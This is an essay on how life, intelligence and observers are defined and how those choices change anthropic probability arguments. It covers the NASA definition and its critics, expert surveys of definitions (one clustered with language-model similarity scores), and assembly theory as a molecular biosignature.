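# Defining Life and Intelligence Formally, and What the Definitions Do to Arguments About Observers

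## Kinds of definition, and how observers enter a probability argument

Scientists and philosophers have proposed hundreds of definitions of life and many of intelligence, but none is generally accepted. This does little harm in most research, but it matters more in what philosophers call anthropic arguments, which take as evidence the fact that we exist as observers, or which observers we are. For instance, cosmologists want to test theories that posit many universes with different physical laws. The favoured method, according to *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), is to treat such a theory as a prediction of what typical observers would see. This requires deciding which beings are observers, and people usually define observers in terms of life, intelligence or consciousness.

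Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, pooled 489 field studies and estimated that there are almost 20 × 10^15 ants, or about 2.5 million for every living human. If ants are observers, and you should think of yourself as a random draw from all the observers now on Earth, then finding yourself human is a coincidence of roughly one in 2.5 million. If ants are not observers, there is no such coincidence to explain. Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, starts from this comparison but calls it naive to conclude directly from it that ants are not observers. By the same reasoning, an Australian could conclude from not being Chinese that Chinese people are unconscious, which is absurd.

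### Six ways to define a word

The standard for a good definition depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts a commission drawing a border, which wants precision, with a mathematician, who wants a definition that leads to further results.

The simplest way to define a word is to point to an example, which philosophers call an "ostensive" definition. This works if the audience picks out the right feature of the example. Someone who hears "red" while looking at a red block might think the word means "hard". Defining life this way is also difficult because scientists disagree about which things count as examples, most often about viruses. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba add, in an article from the University of Colorado Boulder, that any list of living things may be incomplete.

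A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. It succeeds if it enables a reader to use the word too, so two dictionaries can define the same word differently and both succeed. Because it follows usage, it doesn't help with cases where usage is unsettled, which include most of the scientifically interesting ones.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word, so it can't have counterexamples. If someone stipulates that "life" means carbon-based reproducing entities, nothing silicon-based counts as life under that definition. A chemist who thinks silicon-based life is possible will simply use another word for it. We can judge a stipulation only by whether it is consistent and worth adopting.

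An operational definition consists of a test or procedure that people can carry out. The idea comes from the American physicist P. W. Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) opens with this line. Such a definition succeeds if it sorts the cases that researchers actually meet, and its users can tolerate occasional counterexamples. *Life*, in the same encyclopedia, classifies NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", as operational, though the fit is loose because the wording doesn't specify any measurement.

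Philosophers have mostly wanted something stricter, a theoretical definition, whose conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. A single imagined counterexample refutes it. "Unmarried male" fails as a definition of "bachelor" because it includes baby boys and male dogs. A definition can be free of actual counterexamples, or of possible ones as well. "The first President of the United States" fits only George Washington, but it could have fit someone else, whereas "water is H2O" holds (on the standard philosophical view) in every possible case. The stricter standard is the relevant one for life because astrobiologists want to know about organisms that nobody has yet seen.

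A formal definition uses a formula to determine whether, or how far, a thing falls under a term. It seldom matches every ordinary use of the word. Usually it is an attempt at what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This has the odd side effect of making x a member of a member of the pair. Mathematicians accept this because two pairs are still equal exactly when their first components match and their second components match, which is all they need from the definition. An explication should therefore be judged by whether it serves the purpose of the original term. People agree on that purpose for ordered pairs but not for life and intelligence, so a formula for either can be exact and still fail to persuade its critics.

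Five things are handy for trying definitions out on:

- A mule is an animal by anyone's reckoning, but mules are almost always sterile. Read strictly, NASA's definition excludes it.
- A virus evolves, so NASA's definition may well let it in, though it cannot copy itself without a host cell.
- A candle flame takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste, holds its shape and can light another candle. Almost everyone wants it kept out.
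- An ant is alive beyond dispute. The open question is whether it has any experience.
- A chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) does not eat, grow or breed, but it can answer hard questions.

### Alive, intelligent, conscious, observer

People often treat these four properties as one, partly because a healthy adult human has all of them. But life and intelligence can each occur without the other. Bacteria are alive and nobody credits them with much intelligence, while the chatbot does work that takes intelligence in a person and is not alive under any definition based on metabolism.

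Consciousness is distinct from intelligence. A creature is conscious, in the sense philosophers mean here, if there is something it is like to be that creature. Intelligent behaviour is evidence of consciousness, but the strength of that evidence may depend on how the behaviour arose. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, hold that we should presume sophisticated aliens to be conscious, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw this presumption for machines that people have designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so a chatbot could converse as well as an alien and still not be presumed conscious.

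The word may also have no sharp meaning. Birch (2022) considers the view that consciousness is a physical property, but that we can learn this only by investigation, not by analysing the concept. Birch argues that if this view is right, the term "consciousness" is radically indeterminate between a property of neurons found only in mammals and a functional property that many more creatures share. The ant would then be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious, however much anyone learned about ants.

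Unlike the other three terms, "observer" names a role in an argument. An observer is any being that, under the argument's assumptions, could have been the one doing the reasoning. Authors differ on which beings qualify. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott wrote in 1993 of "intelligent observers". Standish prefers the widest class, all conscious beings, but mentions narrower ones, such as beings capable of introspection or beings able to understand anthropic arguments, a class that might not include every human.

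The fullest treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Bostrom rules out rocks, planets, plants and bacteria as observers, so for him being alive is not enough. He considers a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal and a superintelligent computer borderline cases. More surprisingly, he says the same of an ordinary person who knows nothing about the situation under discussion, or who knows about it but is thinking about something else.

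### Reasoning as a random observer

Anthropic arguments run on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the probability you gave hypothesis H before seeing evidence E, and P(H | E) is the probability you should give it afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

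The likelihood is hard to find when the evidence is about oneself. In a large enough universe, someone will make almost any observation whichever theory is true, so "someone observes this" has a probability near one under every theory and cannot help us choose between them. "I observe this" is more informative, but we need a rule to assign it a probability.

Bostrom starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. His first example is a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, one to a cell, where ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win. Bostrom concedes that this alone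 does not prove that 90 per cent is right, since a rule that assigned the correct colour to each prisoner by name would win all hundred bets, but no prisoner could pick that rule except by luck.

In the dungeon, it makes no difference who belongs to the class. If ten of the blue cells hold polar bears instead of humans, a human prisoner's chance of being in a blue cell is 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers, because he knows he is not a bear and can rule out those cells.

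The calculation changes when the hypotheses disagree about how many observers there are. In another of Bostrom's cases, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake and see that your beard is black. Under SSA, this was certain on tails and had a probability of 1/2 on heads, so tails rises to 2/3. If the machine would have made a rock instead of the white-bearded man, the probability of tails stays at 1/2, because you could never have found yourself to be a rock. The probability of tails therefore depends on whether heads would have put a man or a rock in the other room, even though you know you are not in that room.

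The main rival to SSA as Bostrom uses it is the self-indication assumption, or SIA, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If SIA is added to SSA in the two-beards case, heads starts with a probability of 2/3, because heads produces twice as many men. The black beard then lowers that probability to 1/2. Bostrom rejects SIA. One objection is that a philosopher who accepted it would favour a more populous cosmos with enormous confidence before anyone had run an experiment.

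A third version counts observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole observers. Under the strong self-sampling assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from those in its class. Bostrom develops this in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, using the example of a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment, he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room. The length of a moment does not matter as long as all moments are equally long, though Bostrom thinks it may be better to measure them in subjective time. A mind running on a faster computer would then have more moments per second and make up a larger share of the class.

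### Ten like you, and the others

An example shows how much a definition can change the answer. Under both hypothesis A and hypothesis B, there are 10 beings like you. There are also 10 beings of a different kind under A, and 990 under B. You initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely, and your evidence is that you are one of the 10 beings like you.

If the others are in your reference class, SSA gives this evidence a likelihood of 10/20, or 1/2, on A and 10/1000, or 1/100, on B. The ratio is 50 to 1, so the probability of A climbs from 50 per cent to about 98. If the others are outside the class, you were bound to be one of the ten on either hypothesis. Both likelihoods are 1 and you learn nothing. (Under SIA the choice drops out, and A stays at 50 per cent in both cases.)

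| How the others count | Likelihood on A | Likelihood on B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, one each | 1/2 | 1/100 | 98% |
| Only one in ten of them | 10/11 | 10/109 | 91% |
| All of them, by body mass, at a hundredth of yours | 0.99 | 0.50 | 66% |
| None of them | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the second row, a definition that excludes nine-tenths of the others still leaves A at 91 per cent, so tightening the definition makes little difference unless it excludes nearly all of them. Counting observer-moments instead of observers can have the same effect as tightening the definition. If all the others count but each lives a tenth as long as you, the figures are again 10/11 and 10/109.

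The third row keeps the same class and changes only the stand-in, the quantity used in place of a head count. Arguments about the universe at large nearly always need a stand-in, since no one can count observers in other galaxies, and the choice of stand-in can matter as much as the choice of who belongs to the class. For example, ants outnumber us 2.5 million to one, but Schultheiss and colleagues put their dry mass at only about a fifth of ours. A gram drawn at random from the combined dry mass of ants and humans would be human about five times in six. If an argument weighted observers by mass, our being human would therefore be unsurprising, even with every ant in the class.

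Bostrom shows that these problems can't be avoided by restricting the class to observer-moments indistinguishable from your own. Suppose two theories each describe three people in three rooms. The first says that two have black beards and one has a white beard, and the second says that one has a black beard and two have white beards. If you have a black beard, that should favour the first theory, and it does, by 2 to 1, when the class includes all three people. If the class includes only black-bearded people, both theories make your black beard certain, so it is no evidence for either. Astronomical data would be worthless for the same reason if the universe were big enough to contain somebody deluded into seeing whatever we see. The class therefore has to include some observers who differ from you, and Bostrom suspects that how many it includes will always be partly a subjective choice, rather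 like the choice of a prior probability.

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom advises trusting an anthropic argument to the extent that its conclusion survives any reasonable choice of reference class. That test seems sensible, and some arguments fail it badly. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* gives the example of archaeologists who dig up overwhelming evidence that quintillions of Neanderthals once lived. SSA gives strong reason to reject that evidence if Neanderthals are in the reference class, because being a modern human would then be extraordinarily unlikely, but no reason to doubt it if they are outside the class.

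## Defining life from the one example on Earth

NASA's working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", came from a panel the agency organised in 1992. The biochemist Gerald Joyce published it, in almost the same words, in 1994. Nearly every word in it has caused problems. Cleland and Chyba (2002) argue in *Defining 'Life'* that the definition fails, though they report that researchers on the origin of life increasingly accept it.

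### The NASA definition, word by word

All living things need something from their surroundings, so "self-sustaining" can't mean getting by without outside help. It might mean getting by without other living things. That reading excludes parasites, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a counterexample, but it also excludes humans. A tapeworm lives on food that its host has digested, and humans live on other organisms too. On a looser reading, a thing is self-sustaining if it maintains its structure by drawing on its surroundings, which includes tapeworms but also candle flames. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, note that even crystals are self-sustaining in some sense, so the definition has to rely mainly on its reference to evolution to exclude nonliving things.

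The word "chemical" in the definition excludes software. In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, Machery describes Thomas Ray's Tierra, a computer memory in which programs copy themselves, usually with changes, and compete for space. Ray proposed that these programs are living creatures. They undergo a form of selection, so "chemical" is the only word that clearly excludes them, and the definition doesn't explain why life must be chemical.

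"System" could refer to a single organism or to a whole population. Evolution is a change in populations over generations, so no single organism would count as alive under the first reading, whether it is a sterile mule or a fertile horse. Horses qualify if the definition applies to populations, but mules still don't form a breeding population, since each one needs a horse and a donkey for parents.

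One repair is to say that life is the evolving population, and that a mule is a living thing because such populations produced it. Cleland and Chyba object that splitting "life" from "living entities" in this way needs some justification besides rescuing the definition. *Do I Not Live?* (2012), a blog post about a similar definition, describes a case the repair doesn't cover, in which someone builds an organism from scratch that is as complicated and lifelike as any other but can't reproduce. The organism has no evolving ancestors, but it would be odd to call it lifeless.

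The phrase "capable of" makes the definition hard to use. Someone who finds a strange system on another planet can't tell by looking whether it could evolve, and might have to wait a very long time to find out. Cleland and Chyba don't consider this objection decisive, because it is practical and someone may yet devise a test.

They object more strongly to the word "Darwinian". The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that early cells may have metabolised and reproduced before they could copy themselves exactly, and so before natural selection began. Few researchers favour this as a history of life on Earth, but if explorers found such cells elsewhere, we would be unlikely to declare them lifeless because of a definition. The chemist Steven Benner defends the word by arguing that Darwinian evolution is the only way for matter to acquire the properties we value in living systems. That may be true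 of how living things arise, but it doesn't follow that each of them must be able to evolve now.

With a virus, it is unclear where the system ends. A virus particle on its own has no metabolism, but a virus inside a host cell can use the cell's. Knuuttila and Loettgers compare two definitions that lead to opposite conclusions about whether viruses are alive. Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno exclude viruses because they require each living agent to be autonomous, with its own metabolism inside a boundary. Dupré and O'Malley think of life as collaboration, and count matter as living when its lineage takes part in metabolism directly or indirectly. They include viruses because using the host's metabolism is enough. NASA's wording is compatible with either view.

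| | Self-sustaining? | Chemical? | Capable of Darwinian evolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Yes | Yes | No, and it belongs to no breeding population |
| Virus | Only with a host cell | Yes | Yes, as a population |
| Tapeworm | Only with a host | Yes | Yes, as a population |
| Candle flame | On the loose reading | Yes | No, it passes on no inherited variation |
| Tierra program | Only with a computer | No | Yes, as a population |

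### What one family of examples can't tell us

One could also start from the examples and look for what they share, instead of testing a definition against them. Every known cell uses carbon chemistry, water, a membrane, DNA and much the same genetic code. But each of these features, and every combination of them, fits all the examples. Ten shared features yield 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, different rules that correctly classify every cell anyone has examined.

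Adding some non-living things to the list helps a little. A flame eliminates "processes energy" as a definition, and a crystal eliminates "has an orderly structure". But "uses DNA" and "stores inheritable information in some molecule" both survive, because they disagree only about organisms that nobody has found. Another million species of beetle would not help us choose between them. (People who define intelligence by a set of test tasks have a similar problem.)

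Even if millions of species share a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature is essential to life, because all known life descends from a common ancestor. The species inherited their genetic code and did not each arrive at it separately, so for this purpose they amount to a single example. Similarly, a linguist who knew only French, Spanish and Italian might conclude that language requires nouns to have gender, when all three languages inherited it from Latin.

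Some shared features are probably not accidents. The astrophysicist Sara Seager, whom Knuuttila and Loettgers quote, expects any possible biochemistry to give off gases, as all life on Earth does. She relies on basic chemistry as well as the examples on Earth. Without some such theory, we can't tell from the examples which features are essential and which are inherited accidents. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned of "Earth chauvinism" in definitions that privilege our own biochemistry, while others think our biochemistry may be universal.

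This is a serious problem for anthropic arguments about the cosmos, because counting the living observers in the universe depends almost entirely on cases that the examples do not settle.

It has also been a problem in practice. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the Viking biology team later wrote that, without the other data, scientists would almost certainly have taken one experiment's results as presumptive evidence of biology. But another instrument, which was not designed to detect life, heated the soil to as much as 500 °C and found no organic molecules. That finding strongly influenced the verdict, as did proposals that oxidising compounds in the soil had caused the first experiment's results. In effect, scientists had put a biochemical definition (no organic molecules, no life) ahead of a metabolic one. Cleland and Chyba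 add that the instrument would apparently have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

### Water before molecular theory

Cleland and Chyba think that the quarrel over definitions is bound to continue for now, and they explain why by comparing life with water.

A definition in the strict sense analyzes a concept that we already have. This works for "bachelor" because what people have agreed to mean by the word fully determines what a bachelor is. Water, however, is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has named it. A substance can therefore pass every everyday test for a natural kind and still not belong to it. People thought jade was a single kind of stone until chemical analysis and microscopes revealed two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

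Before anyone knew about molecules, the best available definition of water was a list of the properties people recognised it by, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Another substance might fit the list. Someone else might draw up a different list, and there was no way to determine which properties were essential. Alchemists made a worse mistake when they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water".

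Molecular theory resolved this. "Water is H2O" started as a conjecture that chemists could test, and it holds for ice, steam and the unfamiliar kinds of ice that form under high pressure. It doesn't match everyday usage exactly, since sea water contains more than H2O, but it helps explain how sea water differs from stream water. Cleland and Chyba regard it as more a discovery about water than a decision about a word.

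They argue that we still have no theory of living systems comparable to molecular theory, so we list the features by which we recognise life on Earth and debate which ones matter. To make progress, they say, we should try to build candidate living systems in the laboratory and look for life with a separate origin.

All this assumes that life is a natural kind, and Cleland and Chyba admit that it may not be. If it isn't, no theory will settle how to define life, and the definition will always be a choice about language. Even if life is a natural kind, we can't give the correct definition today, because we don't yet have the theory we need.

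Knuuttila and Loettgers question the comparison with water. They argue that modern definitions of life refer to metabolism, thermodynamics and natural selection, which all involve a good deal of theory, rather than to properties we can perceive. This seems right, and it suggests that we know more about life than people once knew about water. But the theory of natural selection describes how populations with inherited variation change. It doesn't settle whether something without inherited variation could be alive, which is the question Dyson's cells raise.

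Knuuttila and Loettgers also accuse Cleland of putting researchers in a double bind. In later work Cleland tells them to seek a theory of life instead of a definition, but warns that a theory built on one example would probably mislead them too. Cleland and Shelley Copley proposed one way out, which is to search the Earth for a "shadow biosphere" of microbes with a different biochemistry from ours. Knuuttila and Loettgers are more hopeful about synthetic biology, whose practitioners already construct forms that don't exist in nature.

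### Machery's dilemma

Machery argues that the everyday concept of life, which we use to judge that a bird is alive and a table isn't, is impossible to define, and that defining life as a scientific concept is pointless. His argument doesn't depend on whether life is a natural kind.

The first claim comes from the psychology of concepts. In experiments since the 1970s, people have classified typical members of a category faster and more reliably than atypical ones. If they were checking each thing against a definition, both should be equally easy to classify. Another experiment found that people take no longer to process words such as "murder" than words such as "kill", although they should if the concept of murder contained the concept of killing plus further conditions. Machery reviews the main current theories of concepts, including those on which people compare a thing with a typical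 case or with remembered individuals, and finds no support for necessary conditions in any of them.

Machery argues that discarding the awkward judgements about mules and viruses would not settle the definition of life. There are many ways to discard judgements, so this would produce many definitions and no principled way to choose one.

Most of this evidence concerns other concepts, and Machery extends it to life by asking why life should be an exception. That inference is reasonable, so no definition of life is likely to match all our ordinary judgements, though many scientists never expected theirs to.

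Machery finds an "embarrassment of riches" among scientific definitions of life. Ethicists and researchers in evolutionary biology, molecular biology, astrobiology, synthetic biology, artificial life and the origin of life have all proposed definitions, which they need for different purposes. Researchers who study life's origin want a permissive definition that covers the simplest systems, while those who build artificial life should want a demanding one, or critics will say that their creations qualify only because the definition is loose. A definition based on evolution is more useful in a laboratory, where people can watch whether something evolves, than on a brief visit to another planet.

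Machery adds that an exact definition can still leave borderline cases. If a "flog" is defined as anything blue and square, some things will be borderline flogs because "blue" is vague. NASA's definition is vague in the same way because "self-sustaining" is vague.

The argument from many disciplines shows that a single definition of life for everyone is a poor goal. It is less convincing as an argument that defining life is pointless, since different definitions could be useful in different fields.

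Machery also notes that when Cleland and Chyba use the mule as a counterexample to NASA's definition, they rely on the everyday concept of life to judge that mules are alive. Yet they hold that the nature of life is for science to discover. A mature theory might overturn some everyday judgements, just as biologists overturned the impression that bats resemble birds more than rodents. It is hard to believe that such a theory would overturn the judgement about mules, but it could easily overturn one about viruses.

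### In defence of definitions

Knuuttila and Loettgers think these critics have misunderstood what scientists use definitions for. The critics assume that a definition of life is supposed to sort everything into living and non-living, but scientists often use one for another purpose.

They argue that NASA's definition mainly helps people from different fields work together. A chemist may take "self-sustaining" to mean metabolism while a geneticist thinks of replication, and the vague term lets both connect their work to a shared question. They say the same of the biochemist Daniel Koshland's seven "pillars" of life, which include energy, regeneration and adaptability. "Energy", for example, means different things in physics, chemistry and biology, so it would be a poor test for whether an object is alive.

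Other definitions guide observation. Astronomers looking for life around other stars can assume only that living things have a metabolism and that metabolism produces gases. When a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight goes through the planet's atmosphere, and gases such as oxygen and methane absorb particular wavelengths. Since geological processes can also produce these gases, the astronomers need to know a lot about lifeless planets as well. Knuuttila and Loettgers call such minimal definitions "diagnostic". (A threshold on the assembly index, a measure of how complex a molecule is, would be another definition of this sort.)

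This is a good defence of what astrobiologists do, but it doesn't help much in deciding who counts as an observer. An astronomer can look for oxygen without deciding whether viruses are alive. But if you are supposed to be a random draw from some class of living things, you need to know what is in the class, and Knuuttila and Loettgers themselves doubt that any set of properties will settle that.

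Smith (2016), in *Life is hard*, argues against the sceptics more directly and calls their view "definitional pessimism". Philosophers disagree about whether a definition must give necessary and sufficient conditions, so Smith sees little reason for biologists to require them, especially if biology does have blurry boundaries. He also thinks the comparison with alchemy is unfair, and prefers to compare the study of life with planetary science before anyone had found planets around other stars.

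Astronomers at that time had only one planetary system to study, but they had a good theory of gravity and knew what a planet was. Smith draws an optimistic conclusion from this, which later discoveries support only in part. Some of the first planets found around other sun-like stars were giants orbiting closer to their stars than Mercury does to the Sun, which few people had expected from our own system. Astronomers could recognise planets from the single example, but they could not reliably infer from it how planets are arranged elsewhere.

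Smith's most practical argument is that scientists will use some definition whatever philosophers tell them, because the evidence the pessimists want is a long way off, and that scientists who are scolded for it will keep their definitions to themselves, where nobody can correct them. In *Life as Adaptive Capacity*, Smith (2018) also argues that thermodynamic, metabolic and evolutionary definitions all point to the same hallmark of life, a uniquely rich capacity to adapt. Smith deliberately doesn't say exactly where life begins. That fits the biology, but anyone counting living things would still have to choose a cut-off.

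### Surveys of definitions

In 2011 Edward Trifonov looked for what definitions of life have in common by counting the words in 123 published definitions and grouping the words by meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine groups, including energy, matter, environment, reproduction and evolution. Trifonov concluded that reproduction and evolution were essential, and proposed that life is "self-reproduction with variations".

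The word count contributed less to Trifonov's definition than it seems to. Zhuravlev (2012), in *Definition by Means of Indefiniteness*, points out that Trifonov calculated the relative frequencies but never used them. He chose the final terms by judging how much they covered, and gave no measure of that. Zhuravlev adds that a soap bubble splitting into two smaller bubbles would satisfy the definition. *Do I Not Live?* offers the opposite counterexample, its own author, who would not satisfy the definition because he or she has no children and plans none.

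Even an accurate word count would show only what definitions usually mention. A feature can be common in definitions without being necessary for life, and a count can't reveal a feature that every definition has missed. Definitions also borrow from one another, so the 123 definitions represent far fewer than 123 independent opinions.

For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) emailed researchers whose published work bears on what life is, and asked each to define it in no more than about three sentences. They analysed 68 answers from 14 countries, including 41 from people working in the United States. The 68 include definitions by two of the study's authors, who wrote theirs without seeing the others.

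The answers vary widely. Andy Adamatzky's answer, "Reproduction. with mutations", is almost the same as Trifonov's, while Chris Fields holds that to be alive is to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive. Bender and colleagues sorted the 68 answers by hand and put 14 in the category for replication, reproduction, evolution and heredity. That is surprisingly few if Trifonov found the common core, but it is probably an undercount, because some of the other answers also mention reproduction.

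By their count, 54 per cent of the answers treated life as a matter of degree. Daniel McShea, for instance, expects earthworms to turn out very alive, viruses much less so and hurricanes only a little. If life is a matter of degree, an argument that equates observers with living things needs a rule for how much weight to give something only slightly alive, as well as a count of living things.

Bender and colleagues then asked three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to score the similarity of every pair of definitions from −1 (incompatible) to 1 (fully aligned). Each model scored each pair six times, three times in each order, and the final score is the average of all 18 scores. They converted each final score r into a distance, √(2(1 − r)), and grouped the definitions with a standard algorithm that starts with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merges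 the closest groups. They used a sharp jump in the distance between merged groups to decide when to stop.

The definitions fell into eight clusters. The two largest, "Cognitive Autonomy" with 24 definitions and "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems" with 21, together contain 66 per cent of the definitions. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign of "emerging consensus". But pairs of definitions in the same cluster had an average similarity of only 0.51, barely inside the range the models were told to use for significant overlap with some differences.

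The clusters are also not very stable. Taken separately, the models produced between 7 and 11 of them. All three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for 53.7 per cent of pairs, which is only a little better than chance. With clusters of the sizes that Bender and colleagues report, about 23 per cent of pairs share a cluster, so three random groupings would agree on 0.233³ + 0.767³, or about 46 per cent, of pairs. The models' raw similarity scores matched better, with correlations between models of 0.73 to 0.81, so the scores are more trustworthy than the cluster boundaries drawn from them.

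In the supplement to the *Biological Theory* version (2026), Bender and colleagues give the clusters from Claude's scores alone, and some look wrong. One, titled "Cognitive Agency", has 25 members, but the model's summary gives theme counts out of 23. The cluster includes McShea, who wrote that biology is not yet ready to define life formally, but the summary gives the whole cluster a consensus definition in terms of purposeful agency.

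Better clustering would fix such errors, but it couldn't show who is right, because it measures only how closely the statements resemble each other. The size of a cluster depends on whom the researchers invited, and Bender and colleagues say that they picked their experts by hand and do not claim a representative sample. Even a representative sample would show only what experts currently think. A survey of naturalists in the seventeenth century, when bats seemed more like birds than rodents, might well have produced a large cluster around the wrong answer.

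## Assembly theory: life as measured molecular complexity

Assembly theory starts from a measurement and doesn't require an agreed definition of life. Its main proponents, the chemist Leroy Cronin and the astrobiologist Sara Walker, argue that only living things make complicated molecules in large numbers. If they are right, a space probe could find life by measuring how complicated the local molecules are, even if the biochemistry was unfamiliar.

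### Counting joins

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps that builds it from its basic parts, when the builder can reuse any piece already made. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, give the example of "abracadabra", whose basic parts are single letters. Its index is 7, and one shortest route is:

1. a + b → ab
2. ab + r → abr
3. abr + a → abra
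4. abra + c → abrac
5. abrac + a → abraca
6. abraca + d → abracad
7. abracad + abra → abracadabra

The last step saves three joins by reusing "abra". Eleven letters with no reusable part would need 10 joins. Repeated doubling builds a row of 64 zeros in 6 joins, so a long object can have a low index if it is repetitive.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, excluding those to hydrogen. A join overlaps an atom in one piece with an atom of the same element in another. Carbon dioxide takes one join, because its two carbon–oxygen bonds share a carbon atom. The amino acid tryptophan has an index of 11, and the yew-derived cancer drug Taxol has an index of about 30. The joins aren't steps a chemist could follow, so a molecule with a low index may still be hard to make.

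Researchers can estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. A tandem mass spectrometer selects molecules of one mass, breaks them up and sorts the fragments by mass. A molecule with many different parts should produce more kinds of fragments than a repetitive one. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than 100 known molecules and found a correlation of 0.89 between the calculated index and the number of fragment peaks.

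### The assembly equation

A single complicated molecule could be a fluke, so the theory also considers copy number, the number of identical copies in a sample. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, combine the two in a quantity called assembly:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

The sum runs over the different kinds of object in the sample. For each kind, aᵢ is the assembly index and nᵢ is the number of copies, while N is the total number of objects, including copies. The index is an exponent because the number of possible objects grows at least exponentially with each join, which makes it harder to produce the same object twice by chance. Subtracting 1 from the copy number means that an object found only once contributes nothing. Dividing by N stops a sample from scoring higher just because it is bigger.

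Suppose a sample has 1,000 molecules, of which 990 are copies of a molecule with index 3 and 10 are copies of one with index 15. The simple molecules contribute e³ × 989/1000, or about 20. The complex ones contribute e¹⁵ × 9/1000, or about 29,400. If those ten complex molecules had all been different, they would have contributed zero. (Siebert and colleagues use a newer version with nᵢ in place of nᵢ − 1, which still leaves out one-offs. It raises the 29,400 to about 32,700.)

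The search for life has so far relied on the assembly index alone. A mass spectrometer detects a molecule only if many copies are present, so anything it detects already meets the copy-number requirement. Marshall and colleagues put the minimum at about 10,000 copies.

### The 2021 experiment

Marshall and colleagues first estimated how complicated a molecule could get by chance. They simulated 3 million branching trees of random joins, in which some joins were up to 10,000 times more likely than others. At an assembly index between 15 and 20, a given molecule had about a 1 in 10²³ chance of forming. That is roughly one molecule in 18 grams of water, far too few for any instrument to detect. The estimate applies to real chemistry only to the extent that real chemistry resembles random joining.

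They then measured real samples. The biological ones included *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, Taxol, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The lifeless ones included quartz, limestone, sandstone, granite and mixtures from two kinds of origin-of-life experiment. One kind passes sparks through simple gases, and the other produces a complex mixture of sugars called a formose mixture. They also tested coal and burned yeast, and analysed four samples without knowing their origin. These were the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay, and two samples of biological material, one about 30,000 years old and the other about 14 million years old.

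For each mixture, the researchers broke up the 15 most abundant ions in a chosen range of masses and took the highest assembly index as the mixture's score. Only samples produced by living things scored above about 15. But the bay sediment and some of the whisky scored below that, so a low score doesn't show that a sample is lifeless.

The blinding was a limited test of false alarms, because only one of the four samples, the meteorite, was lifeless. The threshold also came from the same measurements, so the experiment didn't test a cut-off fixed in advance. The value of 15 depends on the method of calculation too. The 2021 algorithm doesn't always find the shortest route, and *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the same boundary would be 13 or 14 with an exact calculation.

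Using the test in space introduces further errors. Missions to Titan and Europa may carry instruments that break molecules up only once, without first selecting them by mass. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from such data, with a third of the error of the best simple method. The model tends to underestimate high indices, which they welcome because it makes false alarms less likely. But it can overestimate the indices of heavier molecules with long hydrocarbon chains, and the largest organic molecule yet found on Mars is a hydrocarbon chain.

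### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen and colleagues looked for lifeless things with a high index. They calculated indices for molecule-like clusters of atoms that are thought to form before a mineral crystallises around them. They didn't use whole crystals, because the theory applies only to separate, countable objects. Most clusters scored low. One in tourmaline has more than 100 bonds but an index of only 11, or 14 by the 2021 method, because it is so symmetrical. But a cluster in the mineral ewingite scored 18 or 20, and one in ilmajokite scored 18 or 21.

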